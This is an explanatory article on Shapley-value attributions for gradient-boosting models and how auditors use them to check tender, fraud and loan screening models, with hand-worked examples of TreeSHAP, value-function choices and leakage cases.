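# Shapley-value decomposition of gradient-boosting predictions and its use in auditing screening models

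## Screening models, boosted trees and the question an auditor asks

Shapley-value decomposition splits a single prediction of a statistical model among the model's inputs. The parts add up exactly to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Fast algorithms can apply it to gradient-boosting models, which combine many small decision trees. Authorities and banks use such models to search tenders, benefit claims, payments and loan applications for signs of cheating or default. Auditors use the decomposition to find out which inputs the scores depend on. It is harder to say whether the decomposition can also show that a model relies on plausible evidence.

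### Scores that tell people where to look

A screening model scores a large number of cases so that people can investigate the few with the highest scores. A competition authority looking for cartels, for example, cannot inspect every market, but prices and bids are often public and a program can check them at little expense. Harrington and Imhof (2022), in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, describe the result as a basis for opening an investigation, not as conclusive evidence of a cartel. In South Africa, a screen of the cement market helped the authority justify a dawn raid, which prompted cartel members to apply for leniency, and convictions followed. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) likewise states that screens seldom suffice as proof of a breach and that authorities mostly use them to start cases or to decide which to take first.

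Someone has to choose the score above which a case gets attention. Harrington and Imhof note that if the model outputs a probability of collusion, an authority can set the threshold at 0.5, or higher if it worries more about investigating innocent firms. A higher threshold also misses more cartels. In practice, the number of available investigators may determine the threshold.

### From one tree to several hundred

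A decision tree is a series of forks. Each fork compares one input with a cut-off and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a numerical score. A tree for tenders might test whether the bids are close together and, if they are, whether the same firms have bid against each other in earlier tenders. Such a tree is easy to read, and *Decision trees* (2023), a review of the field, gives the form of the explanation: decision D because of condition C. But a small tree is a crude predictor, since it can produce only as many different scores as it has leaves.

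Gradient boosting gets round this by adding trees together. Friedman (1999) worked out the procedure for two classes in *Greedy Function Approximation*. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 past tenders were rigged.

Every tender begins with the same score, which reflects the overall rate of 10%. The score is in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, here 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is −2.20. A log-odds of zero means 50%. (Friedman's two-class formulas use half the log-odds, a difference of scale only.)

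The next step is to calculate each tender's error, which is its label (1 for rigged, 0 for clean) minus its current probability. Rigged tenders have an error of 0.90 and clean ones an error of −0.10.

The program now fits a small tree to these errors. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) describe the exact search available in their widely used software, which tries every possible cut on every input and keeps the one that most reduces the model's misfit, after a penalty for extra complexity. Suppose the best cut separates 200 tenders with a narrow spread of bids from 800 with a wide one. In each leaf, the program adds up the errors and divides by the sum of p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. In the first round, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for every tender. The division turns an error in probability into a step in log-odds. The program multiplies this step by the learning rate, here 0.1,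 before adding it to the score.

| Leaf | Tenders | Rigged | Sum of errors | Leaf value | Step after shrinking | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | 200 | 80 | +60 | +3.33 | +0.33 | 13.4% |
| Wide spread | 800 | 20 | −60 | −0.83 | −0.08 | 9.3% |

The program then recomputes the errors from the new probabilities, fits a second tree to them, and repeats the process. If it could use only this one split, the predicted probability for the narrow-spread group would gradually rise towards 40%, the group's true share of rigged tenders, because at that point the errors in the leaf cancel out. With more inputs, later trees divide the groups further.

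The finished model is a sum:

raw score = starting score + step from tree 1 + step from tree 2 + … + step from the last tree

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw score))

The steps add up in this way in log-odds but not in probability. A step of +1 in log-odds raises a tender at 10% to 23%, but raises one at 0.7% only to 1.9%.

Boosted models have so many trees because of the learning rate. In a simulation with 5,000 training cases, Friedman found that at a rate of 1 the fit to new cases was best after 20 trees and then got worse, as the model began to fit noise. At a rate of 0.06 the fit was best after 1,000 trees, with a misfit of 0.44, compared with 0.60 at a rate of 1. Each tree had eleven leaves, so the 1,000-tree model had 11,000 leaves.

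A model with 11,000 leaves is too large for anyone to read. Each rule is still simple, but the spread of bids may appear in several hundred trees, with a different cut-off in each and below different splits. It may raise the score in some trees and lower it in others. Its effect on one tender is the sum of these small changes, many of which also depend on the values of other inputs. An auditor needs a rule for dividing that total among the inputs, and the Shapley value is one such rule.

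### Measuring how well a model ranks

Developers judge a screening model on held-out cases, which have known outcomes and played no part in fitting the model. Suppose there are ten held-out tenders, three of them rigged. The model gives the two highest scores to rigged tenders, the next two to clean ones, the fifth to the remaining rigged tender, and the last five to clean ones. Investigators have time to check only the top four.

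- Precision is the share of investigated cases that turn out to be offences. Here it is two out of four, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of all offences that the investigators catch: two out of three, or 67%.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen rigged tender scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. There are 21 such pairs and the model has 19 of them in the right order, which gives 0.90. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The curve itself plots recall against the share of clean cases wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off.

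Accuracy, the share of all cases the model classifies correctly, is 70% in this example. A model that flagged nothing would also reach 70%, and its accuracy would be even higher if the offence were rarer.

Rare events also matter when choosing among the other measures. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events. If harmless events outnumber attacks by 100 to 1, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommend precision and recall for rare events. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, defend AUROC against the charge that it misleads when events are rare. They argue that it is meant only to measure ranking, and that no AUROC value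 makes a model useful. For screening, the two positions are closer than they sound, because people who must open the files need to know how many will be worth opening, and they can't learn that from AUROC alone.

### A good test result for a bad reason

None of these measures shows why a ranking is good. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with two collections of Android apps. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps, which came from Chinese app stores in the first collection and from Google Play in the second. A detector that used an established set of inputs had a recall of 96% on the first collection and 85% on the second, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com was among the five inputs that counted most towards a verdict of "harmless", so the detector was partly telling one app store from another.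 Testing it on held-out apps from the first collection could not reveal this, because those apps came from the same stores as the training apps.

Removing the feature that gives away the label may not fix the problem. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which the real articles all came from one news agency, whose name appeared in 99.2% of them. Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles. A simple classifier still scored 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, because the agency's house style was present throughout the text. Verma's three models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on an independently built collection of true and false claims.

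Those detectors worked on software and text, and none was a boosted tree, but boosted trees on tabular data have the same weakness. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) fitted ten kinds of model to a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.893. The researchers classed two of the inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, as markers that follow a diagnosis. Without those two, the AUROC was 0.843. All ten models lost between 0.049 and 0.051, so the choice of algorithm made practically no difference to the size of the drop.

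Using inputs that are consequences of the outcome is usually called target leakage. A fraud model would have this problem if one of its inputs recorded that the account had been frozen. Leakage also has other forms. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five of them on tabular data and found the largest and most consistent inflation of test scores where developers let the labels or the test cases themselves into the fitting.

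### Four questions for an auditor

An audit of what a screening model relies on has to answer four questions.

1. Which inputs move the score?
2. In which direction?
3. Does that match an account of the offence stated beforehand?
4. Does the pattern hold on other data?

Attributions, the parts that a Shapley decomposition assigns to the inputs, bear on the first two. A list of important inputs is of little use unless it also shows whether each input raises or lowers the score. For example, the spread of bids might head the list. Harrington and Imhof explain that colluding firms tend to have more stable prices than competitors because they can change prices only when the cartel agrees, and so respond less to changes in their own costs. By that explanation, a narrow spread should raise the score. If it lowers the score, the high ranking of the spread is a warning about the model.

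An auditor has to write down how collusion should appear in the bids before seeing the attributions, because almost any result could be explained afterwards. Cartels that rig tenders often have the losing firms submit sham bids well above the intended winner's, which leaves a conspicuous gap between the lowest bid and the next. But bids close together can also look like collusion, so an auditor who sees the attributions first could defend either pattern. A prediction made beforehand, such as that the losing bids will cluster and the winning bid will stand apart from them, can turn out to be wrong. Arp and colleagues likewise advise researchers to define the detector's objective in advance and check the correlations it has learned against that objective. They add that a correlation which is spurious for one purpose may be a valid signal for another.

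A screening model can perform worse on data from another place, period or source. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an XGBoost model's AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 on an outside population, and its precision from 43.8% to 22.3%. Some of the loss of precision is due to diabetes being rarer in the outside population (13.3% against 18.5%), because fewer cases among the same number of people means more false alarms for each case detected.

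A model can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors on chest X-rays and found that they lost half their performance at new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance was also suspect, because the models relied on how patients were positioned for the X-ray, which differed between COVID and non-COVID images in both sets of hospitals. An auditor with outside data should therefore check which inputs move the score there, and in which direction, as well as whether the AUROC holds up.

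### Reliance is not evidence

An auditor can check whether a model uses an input from its formula, by computation, without knowing anything about cartels. But this doesn't establish that the input is evidence of the offence in the real world, because a model can use an input that isn't, as the app store and CT scan examples show.

A model can also be right to use an input that has no association with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts each reading for the patient's age, even though age alone does not help predict who is ill. In their simplest example, a measurement equals the truth minus some noise, and both the measurement and the noise are recorded. If the truth is 1 and the noise is 3, the measurement is −2,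 and adding the two recorded numbers recovers the truth. The best model therefore gives both inputs equal weight, although the noise has no association with the truth. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and Shapley values can attribute part of a prediction to it.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot validate a model in any straightforward way by comparing attributions with what they know. That is a serious objection to the third question in an audit. Arp and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend explanation techniques, despite their limitations, because they can reveal spurious correlations. The objection is weaker if the account written beforehand covers factors the model should correct for as well as signs of guilt. For instance, contract size may be no evidence of rigging, but if bids normally spread more widely on large contracts, a good model will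 adjust for size, and an expert can predict this.

A model may also make little or no use of an input that would be good evidence. When two inputs carry the same information, the trees may split on only one of them.

Finally, the program fits the model to labels, which in this field record what past investigators found. Harrington and Imhof point out that the only known cartels are the discovered ones. A tender marked "clean" may be one that nobody examined. An input that predicts where investigators went will then look like evidence of the offence in both the training and held-out cases.

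## A worked example of dividing one prediction among its inputs

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Anyone who applies it to a model must also decide what the model outputs when only some of its inputs are known, and on which scale to measure that output. This example shows how both decisions change the answer, using an invented model with two small trees so that every step can be done by hand.

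### Shapley's rule

Suppose several people, called players, run a business. Any group of them, called a coalition, could run it without the others and would earn some amount. A game in Shapley's sense lists the amount each coalition would earn. A player's marginal contribution is the extra amount a coalition earns when that player joins, and it usually depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution gives each player the average of their marginal contributions over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

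*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a minimal example. A function outputs 1 if two inputs are both positive and 0 otherwise. If both inputs start negative and are switched to positive one at a time, the output stays at 0 after the first switch and rises to 1 after the second, so the input switched second is credited with the whole increase. Each input is second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each 1/2.

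With M players there are M! orders (M! is M × (M − 1) × … × 1). Many of them put the same players ahead of player i, and grouping those orders together gives the usual formula:

φ(i) = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is player i's Shapley value, v(S) is what coalition S earns, and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-player coalition, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

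Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet. Laberge and Pequignot explain them in terms of salaries:

- Efficiency: the salaries add up to what the company earns with everyone there, minus what it earns with nobody.
- Dummy: an employee who never adds anything to any coalition gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two employees who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same salary.
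- Linearity: someone who works for two companies gets the sum of what each would pay separately, and if a company's profits shrink by some factor, so do its salaries.

Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms. Shapley's own list, given in the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, has three because one axiom covers both efficiency and dummies. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) reach the same formula through a condition they call consistency, which requires that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

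The usual argument for preferring Shapley values to other rules is that only they satisfy all the axioms. This argument applies only once v, the function that assigns an amount to each set of inputs, has been fixed. The axioms do not help to choose v, and a model does not specify one.

### Inputs as players

To apply the Shapley rule to a prediction, we treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the total to be divided among them. The output is the prediction when all inputs are known and the baseline when none are. Cases where only some inputs are known are harder, because a tree cannot run with half of its inputs missing. For example, it cannot evaluate a split that compares the number of bidders with a cut-off unless it has the number of bidders.

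When only some inputs are known, the value function usually gives the model's expected output. The known inputs keep their values from the case at hand, and the output is averaged over possible values of the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the main options for choosing those values. An interventional value function takes the unknown inputs from background data without regard to the known ones, while a conditional value function takes them only from cases that match the known values. The two agree only when the inputs are independent, which they hardly ever are in real tenders or benefit claims. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in attributions of this kind.

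The most widely used method for trees, path-dependent attribution, approximates the conditional option with little computation, using counts that the training program stores in each tree.

### Two trees and a hundred tenders

The invented model screens tenders and has three yes-or-no inputs: C (a steep price cut), B (only two bidders) and R (a repeat winner). It has two trees and a starting score of zero.

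- Tree 1 outputs −1 if C = 0. If C = 1, it outputs 0 when B = 0 and 3 when B = 1.
- Tree 2 outputs 0.5 if R = 1 and −0.5 if R = 0.

The training data are 100 tenders, and R is 1 in half of each group.

| | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 30 | 10 |
| C = 0 | 20 | 40 |

Tree 1 outputs 3 for thirty of these tenders, 0 for ten and −1 for sixty, an average of 0.3. Tree 2 averages zero. The baseline is 0.3 in log-odds, or a probability of 57%. The tender we are explaining has C = B = R = 1, so its raw score is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, or a probability of 97%. The attributions must sum to the difference between this score and the baseline, which is 3.2.

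Three inputs form eight coalitions. For the interventional column, all 100 tenders serve as background data.

| Known inputs | Interventional value | Path-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C and B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C and R | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| B and R | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C, B and R | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The columns differ only where C is known and B is not. The tender then has a steep price cut and an unknown number of bidders, so tree 1 outputs either 3 or 0. The interventional method uses all 100 tenders, of which 50 had two bidders, so its value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The path-dependent method uses only the 40 tenders with a steep price cut, because only those reached the fork on number of bidders. Of these, 30 had two bidders, so its value is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

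We compute the attributions by revealing the inputs one at a time. R adds 0.5 in every order, because tree 2 uses only R and tree 1 does not use it. The contributions of C and B depend only on which of the two is revealed earlier, and each comes before the other in three of the six orders.

| | C | B | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, C before B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Interventional, B before C | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
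| Interventional attribution | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Path-dependent, C before B | 1.95 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Path-dependent, B before C | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Path-dependent attribution | 2.175 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Both sets of attributions are exact Shapley values and add up to the right total. Yet interventional attribution gives the price cut (C) twice as much credit as the number of bidders (B), while path-dependent attribution gives it about four times as much. They differ because C and B are correlated. The chance that B = 1 is 0.5 overall but 0.75 when C = 1, so two bidders are more likely when the price was cut steeply. Path-dependent attribution credits C for this association, whereas interventional attribution credits B, the input that the second fork tests.

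An auditor who wants to know what the model's formula does with the number of bidders will prefer 0.9 to 0.525. Someone who wants to know how far news of a steep price cut should change the expected score has reason to want a conditional answer, but the path-dependent figures do not quite give that either. If only B is known, the true conditional average over the 50 tenders with two bidders, of which 30 had a steep price cut, is 1.4. The path-dependent value is 0.6, because the fork on C comes first and its counts (40 against 60) take no account of B. With the true conditional averages, C gets 1.775 and B gets 0.925, which in this example is much closer to the interventional result. The path-dependent method accounts for the correlation only from earlier forks to later ones, so the same function written as another tree can receive different attributions.

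None of the three results shows that the effect of the price cut depends on the number of bidders. A steep cut leads to a leaf worth 3 when there are few bidders and to a leaf worth 0 when there are many. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a finer division that separates each input's own effect from the effects of pairs. With the interventional values, knowing both C and B adds 1.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone. The method gives half of that to each input, so C's 1.8 consists of 1.2 of its own and 0.6 from the pair, and B's 0.9 consists of 0.3 of its own and 0.6 from the pair. If the account written before the audit predicted that price cuts matter mainly when there are few bidders, it can be compared with these numbers.

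### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every coalition

A short recursive program can compute the path-dependent value of one coalition. Starting at the top of the tree, it follows the case's own branch at each fork on a known input. At a fork on an unknown input, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases that went each way. For example, when only B is known, the program follows both branches at the fork on C. One branch, with a weight of 0.6, gives −1. The other, with a weight of 0.4, leads to the fork on B, where the program follows the tender's own branch and gets 3. The weighted average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6.

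The number of coalitions doubles with every additional input. Lundberg, Erion and Lee give the running time of this direct approach as O(TL2^M), where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of inputs. This means that the work grows in proportion to TL2^M. A model with 500 trees, 32 leaves in each and 30 inputs would need about 17 trillion steps to explain one case.

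Sampling some of the orders works for any kind of model, but it is slow if the results have to be precise. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-noise attributions for their experiments on a kidney disease model with 333 inputs would have taken almost two days of processor time, and the effects of pairs of inputs more than three years.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values by working through leaves instead of coalitions. The model is a sum of trees and each tree is a sum of leaves, so by linearity the program can compute attributions for each leaf separately and add them up. An input that is not on the path to a leaf does not affect whether a case reaches it, so by the dummy axiom the program can ignore that input for that leaf.

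The path to the leaf worth 3 passes through two forks, the first testing C and the second testing B. If C is unknown, the first fork has a weight of 0.4, the share of training tenders that take the branch toward this leaf. If C is known, the weight is 1, because the tender being explained takes that branch. The corresponding weights at the second fork are 0.75 if B is unknown and 1 if B is known. The leaf contributes 3 times the product of the two weights to a coalition. With C known and B unknown, it contributes 3 × 1 × 0.75 = 2.25.

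The Shapley formula weights a coalition only by its size, so the program doesn't need to keep the coalitions apart. It needs one running total per size. These totals are the coefficients of a product with one factor for each input on the path, in which the power of y counts the known inputs:

(0.4 + y) × (0.75 + y) = 0.30 + 1.15y + y²

The 0.30 is for the empty coalition, the 1.15 is the total for the two one-input coalitions, and the final 1 is for the two-input coalition. A path with ten different inputs has 1,024 coalitions but only eleven coalition sizes. As the program moves down the tree, it multiplies in a new factor at each fork. If the path tests the same input again, the program replaces that input's old factor with a combined one.

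At the leaf, the program removes each input's factor in turn to calculate that input's contribution. Removing C's factor leaves 0.75 + y, whose coefficients are 0.75 for size 0 and 1 for size 1. The two sizes have equal weight, so the coefficients average 0.875. Knowing C raises its own figure from 0.4 to 1, a difference of 0.6, so C gets 3 × 0.6 × 0.875 = 1.575 from this leaf. The same calculation for B gives 3 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.525.

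The rest of C's attribution comes from the leaf worth −1. This leaf lowers the expected output by 0.6 while C is unknown and has no effect once C is known to be 1, so C gains another 0.6. The total is 2.175, as before.

Removing a factor takes up to D steps, where D is the depth of the tree, the largest number of forks between the top and any leaf. The program does this for up to D inputs at each leaf, so the total number of steps becomes O(TLD²). If the 500 trees have a depth of 5, that is 400,000 steps instead of 17 trillion. Lundberg and colleagues checked the program against the direct approach on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 inputs.

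An older shortcut is faster still but unreliable. It follows the case down each tree and credits each change in the expected output to the input tested at that fork, so it considers the inputs only in the order the tree tests them. In the tender example it would give C 1.95 and B 0.75. Lundberg, Erion and Lee use two small models of disease risk to show how the shortcut can fail. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both cough and fever and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 to that risk for anyone with a cough. Cough therefore matters more in the second model, and its tree splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the shortcut's credit for cough falls from 40 in the first model to 25 in the second, while the Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

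### Comparing the case with background cases

Interventional attribution uses a different algorithm, which compares the explained case with one background case at a time. Known inputs take their values from the explained case, and unknown inputs take theirs from the background case. The program follows both cases down the tree and applies three rules.

- If both cases take the same branch, it follows that branch.
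- If they part at an input it has not yet noted on this path, it follows both branches and notes, for each branch, which of the two cases the input's value came from.
- If they part at an input it has already noted, it stays with the case it chose before, since one input cannot have two values at once.

Suppose the program reaches a leaf having noted *a* inputs from the explained case and *b* inputs from the background case. The path leads to this leaf only when all *a* inputs are known and none of the *b* inputs are. An input from the explained case therefore matters only if it is the last of the *a* to become known, while none of the *b* are known. An input from the background case matters only if it becomes known right after all the *a* inputs, which diverts the path from the leaf. Laberge and Pequignot prove that this reduces the Shapley sum to two weights. Each of the *a* inputs gets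 the leaf's value times (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!, and each of the *b* inputs gets minus the leaf's value times *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!.

One background tender has C = 0 and B = 0. The two cases take different branches at the top of tree 1. The background tender's branch ends at −1, with a = 0 and b = 1, so C gets −1 × −1 = 1. The other branch splits on B, where the two cases differ again. Its leaf worth 3 has a = 2 and b = 0, which gives C and B 1.5 each, and its leaf worth 0 adds nothing. In total, C gets 2.5 and B gets 1.5, which add up to 4, the difference between 3 and −1. The calculations for the other background tenders are even shorter.

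| Background tender | Number | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0, B = 0 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C = 0, B = 1 | 20 | 4.0 | 0 |
| C = 1, B = 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| C = 1, B = 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 | | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Each row shows why this tender scores higher than a particular other tender. An auditor can compare the suspicious tender only with the 40 that had neither a steep price cut nor a shortage of bidders. This comparison assigns 2.5 to C and 1.5 to B, and it is easier to explain to a colleague than a comparison with the average of all tenders.

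The running time grows in proportion to the number of background cases. The SHAP library's documentation recommends choosing 100 to 1,000 at random, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their 2019 experiments. The attributions are exact only for the sample, so they are noisy estimates of those for the full archive. If half the tenders in a large archive had two bidders, the share in a random sample of 100 would typically be off by about five percentage points, which would move the 1.5 in the table of coalitions by about 0.15.

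An analyst can also choose a variant without meaning to. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) records that the SHAP library used interventional attribution by default. According to the documentation, since version 0.47 the library has defaulted to interventional attributions if the user supplies background data and to path-dependent ones otherwise. Two analysts could thus explain the same tender with the same model and software, and report 1.8 and 2.175 for the price cut. The library can check that the attributions add up to the model's output, but both results would pass. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know which variant the analyst used, which the term "SHAP values" does not specify.

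### Faster and more stable algorithms

Speed matters when an audit involves attributions for every case in an archive. Mitchell et al. (2022), in *GPUTreeShap*, note that computing attributions can take longer than training the model. Their version for graphics processors ran up to 19 times faster than TreeSHAP on two conventional 20-core processors. Linear TreeSHAP, also from 2022, changed the algorithm so that running time grows with D rather than D², but it suffers from rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a first version of Linear TreeSHAP that was even less stable, and introduces a method that avoids the problem.

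The new method replaces the totals for each coalition size with an average over probabilities. It treats every other input as known with probability p and calculates how much the input in question adds on average. Averaging that result over all values of p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. For B at the leaf worth 3, the other input is C, whose figure is 1 with probability p and 0.4 otherwise, or 0.4 + 0.6p on average. Over all values of p this averages 0.7, the same number that TreeSHAP produces by removing a factor.

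Since 0.4 + 0.6p is a straight line, evaluating it once, at p = 0.5, would have been enough to find its average. Longer paths produce curves, which a standard technique, Gauss-Legendre quadrature, can average exactly using about half as many well-chosen values of p as there are different inputs on the path.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) always uses eight values. This gives exact results for paths with up to 16 different inputs, and in the paper's tests on deeper trees the remaining error was too small to show up in the usual number format. On 12 XGBoost models, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on a conventional processor. Explaining 1,000 cases with a model of 1,000 large trees took 7.7 seconds, compared with 29.0 seconds for TreeSHAP.

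They also found that TreeSHAP loses accuracy in very deep trees, because the totals for the middle coalition sizes become large and then almost cancel, which magnifies rounding errors. As they deepened an image-recognition model, TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32, and its attributions no longer reliably added up to the score. This probably affects few existing audits, because Mitchell et al. found that high-performing boosted models almost never go deeper than 16. XGBoost's developers have nevertheless merged the new method into their code to replace TreeSHAP. The SHAP library uses that code for path-dependent attributions of XGBoost models, so its users get the change automatically.

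*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable error, then calculates in advance how many values of p will be enough. The method also covers interventional attributions and other kinds of model. The guarantee does not cover rounding or the error from using a sample as background data. Another algorithm, Woodelf, also computes interventional attributions for trees, and the shapiq package uses it, if installed, for larger jobs.

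These programs compute the same quantities as their predecessors. An auditor still has to choose a value function, and that choice determines whether 1.8 or 2.175 is the right figure.

### Log-odds or probability

The attributions are in log-odds, and together with the baseline they sum exactly to the raw score: 0.3 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.5. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the price cut multiplies the odds by about 6, the number of bidders by 2.5 and the repeat winner by 1.6. Together they raise the odds from 1.35:1 to 33:1.

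Most readers would prefer percentage points, but if the attributions are converted one after another, the points each input receives depend on the order. Starting from the baseline of 57.4%, C raises the probability to 89.1%, B to 95.3% and R, the repeat winner, to 97.1%, so R adds only 1.8 points. In the opposite order, R adds 11.6 points and C's contribution falls from 31.6 points to 12.5. This happens because the same step in log-odds adds fewer points near 0% or 100%, so an input converted last, when the probability is already high, adds little.

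To avoid this, the game can use probability as its output from the start. The value of a coalition is then the average probability over the background data, and the Shapley formula averages each input's contribution over all orders. For the example tender, using the interventional value function, the baseline becomes 50.2%, which is lower than 57.4% because it is the average probability rather than the probability of the average score. C gets 29.5 points, B 11.6 and R 5.7, which together with the baseline add up to 97.1%, apart from rounding. R no longer adds the same amount in every order. It adds 7.8 points if it becomes known first and 2.3 if it becomes known last. On the probability scale, R's attribution therefore depends on C and B, even though R is the only input in its tree.

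Listing all the coalitions is easy with three inputs but not with thirty, and TreeSHAP's shortcut does not work for probabilities, because a probability is not a sum of tree outputs. Lundberg and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a conversion such as the one from log-odds to probability. Their fast method for other output scales processes the background cases one by one and relies on an approximation. The SHAP library therefore offers probability only with interventional attribution, and for XGBoost models it explains the log-odds by default.

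Log-odds work as well as probabilities for choosing which cases to investigate, because both rank the cases in the same order. Log-odds also show more clearly what drives the highest scores, where each further input seems to add almost nothing in percentage points. Percentage points make more sense when someone acts on the probability itself, for example by comparing it with a fixed threshold such as 50%.

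## Averaging attributions over many cases

An attribution explains a single score, but an audit usually concerns the whole model. Auditors therefore commonly compute attributions for many cases and rank the inputs by their average absolute attribution. The ranking is easy to read, but it omits the direction of each effect and hides large effects that occur in only a few cases.

### One hundred tenders instead of one

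In the invented tender model, C stands for a steep price cut, B for only two bidders and R for a repeat winner. The table gives interventional attributions for all 100 tenders in the archive, which are also the background data.

| | Tenders | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, B = 1 | 30 | +1.80 | +0.90 |
| C = 1, B = 0 | 10 | +0.90 | −1.20 |
| C = 0, B = 1 | 20 | −1.45 | +0.15 |
| C = 0, B = 0 | 40 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
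| Average with signs | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average without signs | 100 | 1.26 | 0.60 |

R gets +0.5 for the 50 repeat winners and −0.5 for the other 50, so its two averages are 0 and 0.50.

The signed averages of the interventional attributions are zero because the same tenders serve as cases and as background. Each interventional attribution is an average of comparisons with background tenders. Comparing a tender that has both C and B with one that has neither gives +2.5 for C and +1.5 for B, and the reverse comparison gives −2.5 and −1.5. Every comparison occurs in both directions, so the values cancel. Path-dependent attributions do not cancel exactly, but their signed averages here are only 0.15 for C and −0.15 for B. Neither set of signed averages measures how much the model uses an input.

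The mean absolute attribution is the average size of the attributions, ignoring their signs. The price cut moves the score up or down by an average of 1.26 in log-odds, about twice as much as the number of bidders does.

Without the signs, however, an auditor cannot use the ranking to answer the second question, which is whether an input raises or lowers the score. If the two leaves of tree 2 changed places, being a repeat winner would lower the score instead of raising it, but R would still have a mean absolute attribution of 0.50. An auditor who had predicted that repeat winners look suspicious could not tell from the ranking which of the two models they had.

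### Averages for groups

Signed averages are useful when they cover only part of the archive. The 50 tenders with two bidders have an average raw score 2.2 higher than the other 50. Since attributions add up to each score, the differences between the two groups' average attributions add up to this gap. B averages +0.6 in the first group and −0.6 in the second, which accounts for 1.2. C averages +0.5 and −0.5, which accounts for the other 1.0. C contributes this much because 30 of the tenders with two bidders had a steep price cut, compared with 10 of the others.

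SHAP's online tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies this subtraction to the gap between a simulated loan model's scores for men and women. Both sexes are equally likely to default in the simulation, but when it under-reports women's income, the XGBoost model gives women a higher average risk, and almost the whole gap is attributed to reported income. The tutorial notes that the result would be the same if women really did earn less, so the split shows which input accounts for the gap but not whether the gap is an error.

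Another scenario contains two faults that offset each other. The simulation under-reports women's defaults, which lowers their predicted risk, and shortens their recorded job history, which raises it. The overall gap is too small to measure, but splitting it by input shows two large gaps in opposite directions. The first is attributed to a purchase score for a brand that women favour, which acts as a proxy for sex because the two are correlated. The second is attributed to job history. When the tutorial adds sex as an input, the purchase score's share of the gap moves to sex, while job history's share does not change. This suggests that the first gap came from the labels and the second from a badly measured input.

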